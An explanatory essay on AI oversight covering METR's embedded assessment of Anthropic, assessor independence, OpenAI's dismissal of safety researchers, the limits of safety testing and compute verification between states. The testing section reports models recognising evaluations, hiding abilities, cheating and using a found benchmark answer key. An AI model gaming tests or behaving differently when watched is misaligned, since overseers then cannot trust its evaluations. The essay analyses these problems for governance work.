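METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic redacted a report and whether its conclusions depended heavily on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which readers of heavily edited reports usually don't.

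Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely, including one that did not fully endorse the company's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports another finding, that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Regulators and rival companies would want to know that, and an outsider could hardly have worked it out from the finished models.

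Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust METR, so its independence matters more than it would if anyone could repeat its analysis. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before METR's new access began, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

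METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the threshold is some evidence against this criticism, since a captured assessor could easily have agreed. But the disagreement was mild, and the review accepted the company's main conclusion. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally. Friendships and shared offices are harder to cover in such criteria, especially because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked together.

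### How many assessors there are

Six organisations have announced arrangements with Anthropic or OpenAI: METR, SecureBio, Accenture, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic is also in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into. The six have different expertise. A specialist in biological risks may not be able to judge whether a company's monitors would catch a deceptive agent, and a company that sells tools for looking inside models may have little experience of checking how managers make decisions.

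METR serves the most developers. Besides its work at Anthropic and OpenAI, it ran a pilot assessment in February and March 2026 of the risks from AI agents inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, so four of the accord's six signatories have worked with the same nonprofit. Nvidia and SpaceX did not take part.

This concentration has advantages, because an assessor that has seen four companies can tell whether one is unusually careless and can reuse a good test at the others. But the four companies also share METR's blind spots, and a breach at METR could expose the secrets of several competitors. In two notable security incidents at METR earlier this year, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached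 no sensitive information.

The size of particular projects is a better measure of supply than the total staff of these organisations, because many employees do research or administration and only some can interpret a developer's internal evidence. METR and Redwood's attack on OpenAI's monitoring system took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks. METR's team at Anthropic can do that much work in a week.

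If all six signatories wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 people. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, enough to pay 36 people for roughly ten years at about $195,000 each, the top salary below senior leadership at Britain's AI Security Institute. But METR needs the money for other projects too, and AI companies can offer the same people several times as much, so the budget may still not be enough to fill the positions.

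Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is at least $400 million a year, about five times the annual budget of Britain's institute. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than a nonprofit to stay on good terms with AI developers. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

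Companies without an assessor had only four weeks from the December meeting to hire one. A large consulting or accounting firm can supply people that quickly, but they may not understand frontier models. In EconoTimes' report, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. If suitable assessors are scarce, a company can still meet the accord's deadline by hiring an unsuitable one.

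### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded assessor learns a lot from talking with employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about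 safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company needs rules about what employees may tell outsiders, even those it has invited, and an employee who ignores those rules can do real damage. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. An engineer who isn't sure what she may say can protect herself by telling the assessor only what is in the official documents. Although METR can disclose redactions, it has no way to report what employees chose not to mention.

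METR's relationship with OpenAI continued after the dispute. METR published its work on the monitoring system on 22 October, and the agreement for embedded assessment came the following month. Clear written rules about what staff may discuss with assessors would reduce the uncertainty, particularly if assessors could publish them.

Existing law gives little protection to employees who talk to outside assessors. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover safety staff who report to the authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who talk to METR. They also exclude contractors, so an embedded assessor who finds something alarming has less protection than a safety employee does.

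### What a legal mandate would add

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what the AI arrangements lack. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. They also see confidential records, so the authority can act on information the public never sees.

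A law could give AI assessors a similar position. It would cover developers that have not volunteered, including those that never signed the accord, and it would keep an assessor in place after a critical report. It could also require assessors to send an unredacted version of each report to a regulator. Anthropic could then keep its research methods from competitors while a regulator with the power to respond saw the evidence about a warning threshold.

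Legislators could also settle questions the accord leaves open, such as who qualifies, who pays and whether employees may speak freely. Audits in other fields offer models, such as accreditation and the central payment of auditors in the Gujarat trial. Some critics want more than the outside audits or government evaluators that bills in Congress would require. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that reducing AI's harms would take robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

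A law that required every frontier developer to have an outside assessor at once might spread the few experienced assessors too thinly, or leave the remaining places to firms that follow a checklist. The required minimum could also become the most that a company allows. Anthropic might never have offered METR a desk if the law had required only an annual report. A legislature could reduce these risks by starting with the few largest developers and setting a minimum level of access that companies may exceed.

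A legal right to evidence would not have made METR's assessment of Anthropic much more certain. METR had already seen the material that the public could not see, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's assessors and Anthropic's own researchers were still unsure how to combine it into an overall judgment.

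## What current tests can and cannot establish

More staff and better access would let assessors settle some questions about AI systems, but nobody has a reliable method yet for others, including some that METR faced at Anthropic.

### Procedure, capability and behaviour

| Claim | Example | What more staff and access would add |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its procedure | It ran every test in its safety framework before release | Usually enough to settle the claim |
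| The model showed a capability in a test | It completed a simulated attack on a company's network | More attempts and better tools, but no proof that an ability is absent |
| The model will behave safely in use | It will not misuse the access that its users give it | Better estimates, but no proof |

A company's records usually show whether it followed its procedure. An assessor can compare the date of a test with the date of a release and ask the engineers what they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds few external checks of this kind, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised audits exist. Overcoming these obstacles does not require a scientific advance. But such checks do not establish whether the procedure is adequate, and the frameworks rarely set numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

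A capability is harder to confirm because the assessor has to get the model to demonstrate it. One genuine success is normally enough to show that the model has the capability. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes successes that were not genuine. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a web research benchmark, and on some questions the model identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

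Failure proves much less. The British testers who obtained an anthrax recipe from a chatbot would have recorded a safe result if they had stopped at its first refusals. Even many failures leave room for doubt. If a model fails in $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

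If testers fail in all 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be 1 percent, and a million attempts by users would then produce 10,000 successes. This calculation also assumes that users try only what the testers tried, but a criminal with better software or more patience may succeed where every tester failed. A model might also underperform deliberately, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* illustrates this possibility with a model that hides a dangerous ability.

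The hardest claim to establish is that a model will behave safely in use, because this is a prediction about situations nobody has tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. A model that can break into a network in a test may never try to do so for a customer, or may try only when the customer's instructions make it the easiest way to finish a job. Tests cover a sample of tasks, and customers add tools, permissions and incentives that the testers did not include.

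### When a model recognises a test

Tests predict how a model will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both settings, and models can increasingly tell the settings apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. All twelve are older than today's leading models.

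Models can also recognize tests without being prompted. Britain's AI Security Institute published its latest findings on the subject in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Considering the possibility does not necessarily mean that a model concluded it was in a test or acted on the idea.

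This example uses invented numbers to show how a model's ability to recognise a test affects the reliability of a good result. Suppose that 20 percent of models are unsafe and that a safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time. An unsafe model passes 10 percent of the time if it behaves as it would in use, and 95 percent of the time if it recognises the test and hides its behaviour.

| How often an unsafe model hides its behaviour | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model which passed is unsafe |
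|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 3% |
| In 48% of tests | 51% | 12% |
| In 96% of tests | 92% | 19% |

In the first row, a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 20 percent to 3 percent. In the last row, a pass barely changes that probability, because safe and unsafe models pass almost equally often. The last row would apply to Mythos 5.2 only if an unsafe version of it hid its behaviour every time it considered that it might be in a test. The middle row would apply if it did so in half of those cases.

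Researchers disagree about how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, using a task on which models tended to cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task measured its behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the same sentence cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

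*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, has mixed results on whether models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. This does not show that suspicion made it safer, since the most obvious tests may also have contained the most obvious dangers. In one case a model wrote that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

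But a model can recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1 percent of real conversations. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts such signs were connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Without those, a reader cannot tell which row of the table applies.

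Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that recognition may be more common and its models' covert abilities stronger than the company believes.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it assumes that nothing in a simulation matters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such behaviour matters because the model would do real damage if it mistook a real system for a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model expected an examiner, because it shows little about what the model does without one.

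### What better testing could recover

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the problem a simple measure. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some behaviour in tests and $P_D$ the rate in ordinary use. The evaluation differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D.$$

In one hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10 percent. If the rate in tests is 20 percentage points lower than in use, the true rate is 25 percent and the claim is false, although the test seemed to support it. A claim that the model can scheme still holds despite this gap, because the testers saw it happen. The gap weakens any claim about how often the model schemes, and a claim that the rate is below a safe limit may be false.

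Running more of the same tests does not help measure how much a model's behavior differs between test-like and realistic settings. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference. For example, on an equal mixture of the two settings, a model that always behaves well in test-like settings and never in realistic ones gets the same score as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

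Repeating each task in a setting close to real use and comparing the results would help. This takes staff, computing power and records of how people use the model, so part of the gap is a lack of ordinary verification capacity. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built realistic simulations of a research assistant inside an AI company to see whether models would sabotage safety research. The four models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably tell the simulations from real use. That result dates from April and covers models that were already several generations old, and testers have to make their simulations more convincing each time the models improve.

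Some tasks cannot be tested realistically. Assessors cannot release a model onto a real power grid to see whether it acts safely, and a scenario they invent to provoke deception may have no real-world counterpart. In such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues would treat the safety claim as undetermined until better evidence appears.

Outside assessors have already run into this limit. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research received early versions of Opus 4.6 and found the model so aware of being tested that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR named the same problem as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of that model. Apollo Research already had specialists and access to the model, so a law granting it access would not have enabled it to reach a conclusion.

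For claims about a model's behaviour in use, governance is limited by the lack of a verification method, which a stricter rule would not have produced. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for scientifically rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. A developer can sign the code in good faith without knowing how to minimise the risk of deception.

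### Agreements between states

Within one jurisdiction, a legislature can pass a rule and build the means of checking it later, as the EU did with high-risk AI systems. Rival states can rarely do this. A government that limits its own AI development falls behind if the other side cheats. It therefore has good reason to refuse any limit it cannot check, so verification capacity affects which rules exist.

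In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm that a state has described its declared computing work accurately and that it has no undeclared computing power. The study covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months. It proposes six layers of checks, each of which could, in its complete form, verify compliance by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

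| Layer | How it would work | Position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some versions common, none yet safe against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun part of the declared work to see whether it matches | Unsolved technical problems |
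| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Each state's agencies gather their own evidence | In use for other purposes, but hard for third parties to confirm |

The layers that rely on people are closest to being ready for use, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers could give much more reliable results once somebody has built them and tried to break them.

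*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and asks which part of such a system would fail first. It concludes that states could monitor chips they know about, because in the worst case inspectors could cut the power. States could also track new chips, since a handful of companies control the essential steps of production. Finding existing chips that a state has hidden is harder, and gets harder as the amount of computing power that matters shrinks.

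Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing power. A site with 10,000 of these draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At 1,000 chips the cooling looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think sites above 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that threshold rests on a single study of satellite images. They cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

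Sites of these sizes could train models that reach existing or proposed compute thresholds. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 290 days. One of the eight proposals would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which the 100 chips in the container could reach in the same time.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary at the American energy department, is more sceptical in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but doubts that they can restrain its development worldwide. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and weigh uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds. He argues that a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as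 one forecasting the weather.

Koonin overstates when he writes that there is no facility to inspect. Frontier training requires buildings that satellites can find and chips that very few factories can make. He is right that a picture of the building does not show what the chips are doing. The taps and sensors are meant to fill that gap, but in 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitoring known chips as unfinalised proposals. Koonin's argument is stronger for smaller models, and it grows stronger as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

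He also objects that states keep agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and abandon them when it requires more. Baker and colleagues answer that rivals have cooperated before when they shared an extreme risk, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. Good verification also reduces this sacrifice, because a state gives up less by complying when it can see that its rival is complying too. But neither the six layers nor the search for hidden chips determines what happens after an inspector finds a violation.

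Koonin would limit international agreements to narrow dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons or attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which works because it happens at the company that makes the DNA, where there is a physical product to stop. An agreement not to use AI to design a pathogen has no such checkpoint and could be harder to verify than a limit on computing power. Domestically, he wants developers to keep detailed records for a government body, and public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internals what it has learned and what it will do. Of his proposals, this research is the most relevant to the missing methods.

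### When the measurable rule misses the harm

Governments are drawn to computing thresholds because an inspector can check them without deciding whether a model is dangerous. But the amount of computation is only an indirect measure of the harm a model could do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect proof that a model stayed below a computing limit, or below a set score on a risk test, would not show whether the limit addresses the danger.

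A fixed compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of danger as algorithms improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and that better algorithms halve the requirement every year. After three years it takes 1.25 × 10²⁵, and a law with a threshold still at 10²⁶ misses every dangerous model trained with an amount between the two. The legislature can lower the threshold to an eighth of its old value, but the rule is then harder to enforce, because it covers more developers, including some whose models are harmless, and the facilities that could break it are smaller and easier to hide.

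Companies can also meet a measurable requirement without serving its purpose. After Italy made OpenAI ask users their age, a child could pass the check by typing a false date of birth. A law that required models to score below a set level on a deception test would reward developers whose models recognise the test.

Duties that name the goal itself, such as "appropriate" accuracy or "rigorous" evaluation, avoid this problem, but nobody can say with confidence whether a company has met them. SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its threshold determines which developers have to publish a safety framework, and the framework deals with the risks. If the threshold is outdated, the law applies to the wrong companies, which is a smaller mistake than declaring a dangerous model safe because it took less computing power to train.

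A legislature can also decide who bears the burden when tests are inconclusive. It could let a developer release a model only for uses where an assessor has been able to compare its behaviour with the test results, or require close monitoring for all other uses. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A rule that put the burden on developers would work without a better test, but it would hold back safe models along with unsafe ones until someone could tell them apart.
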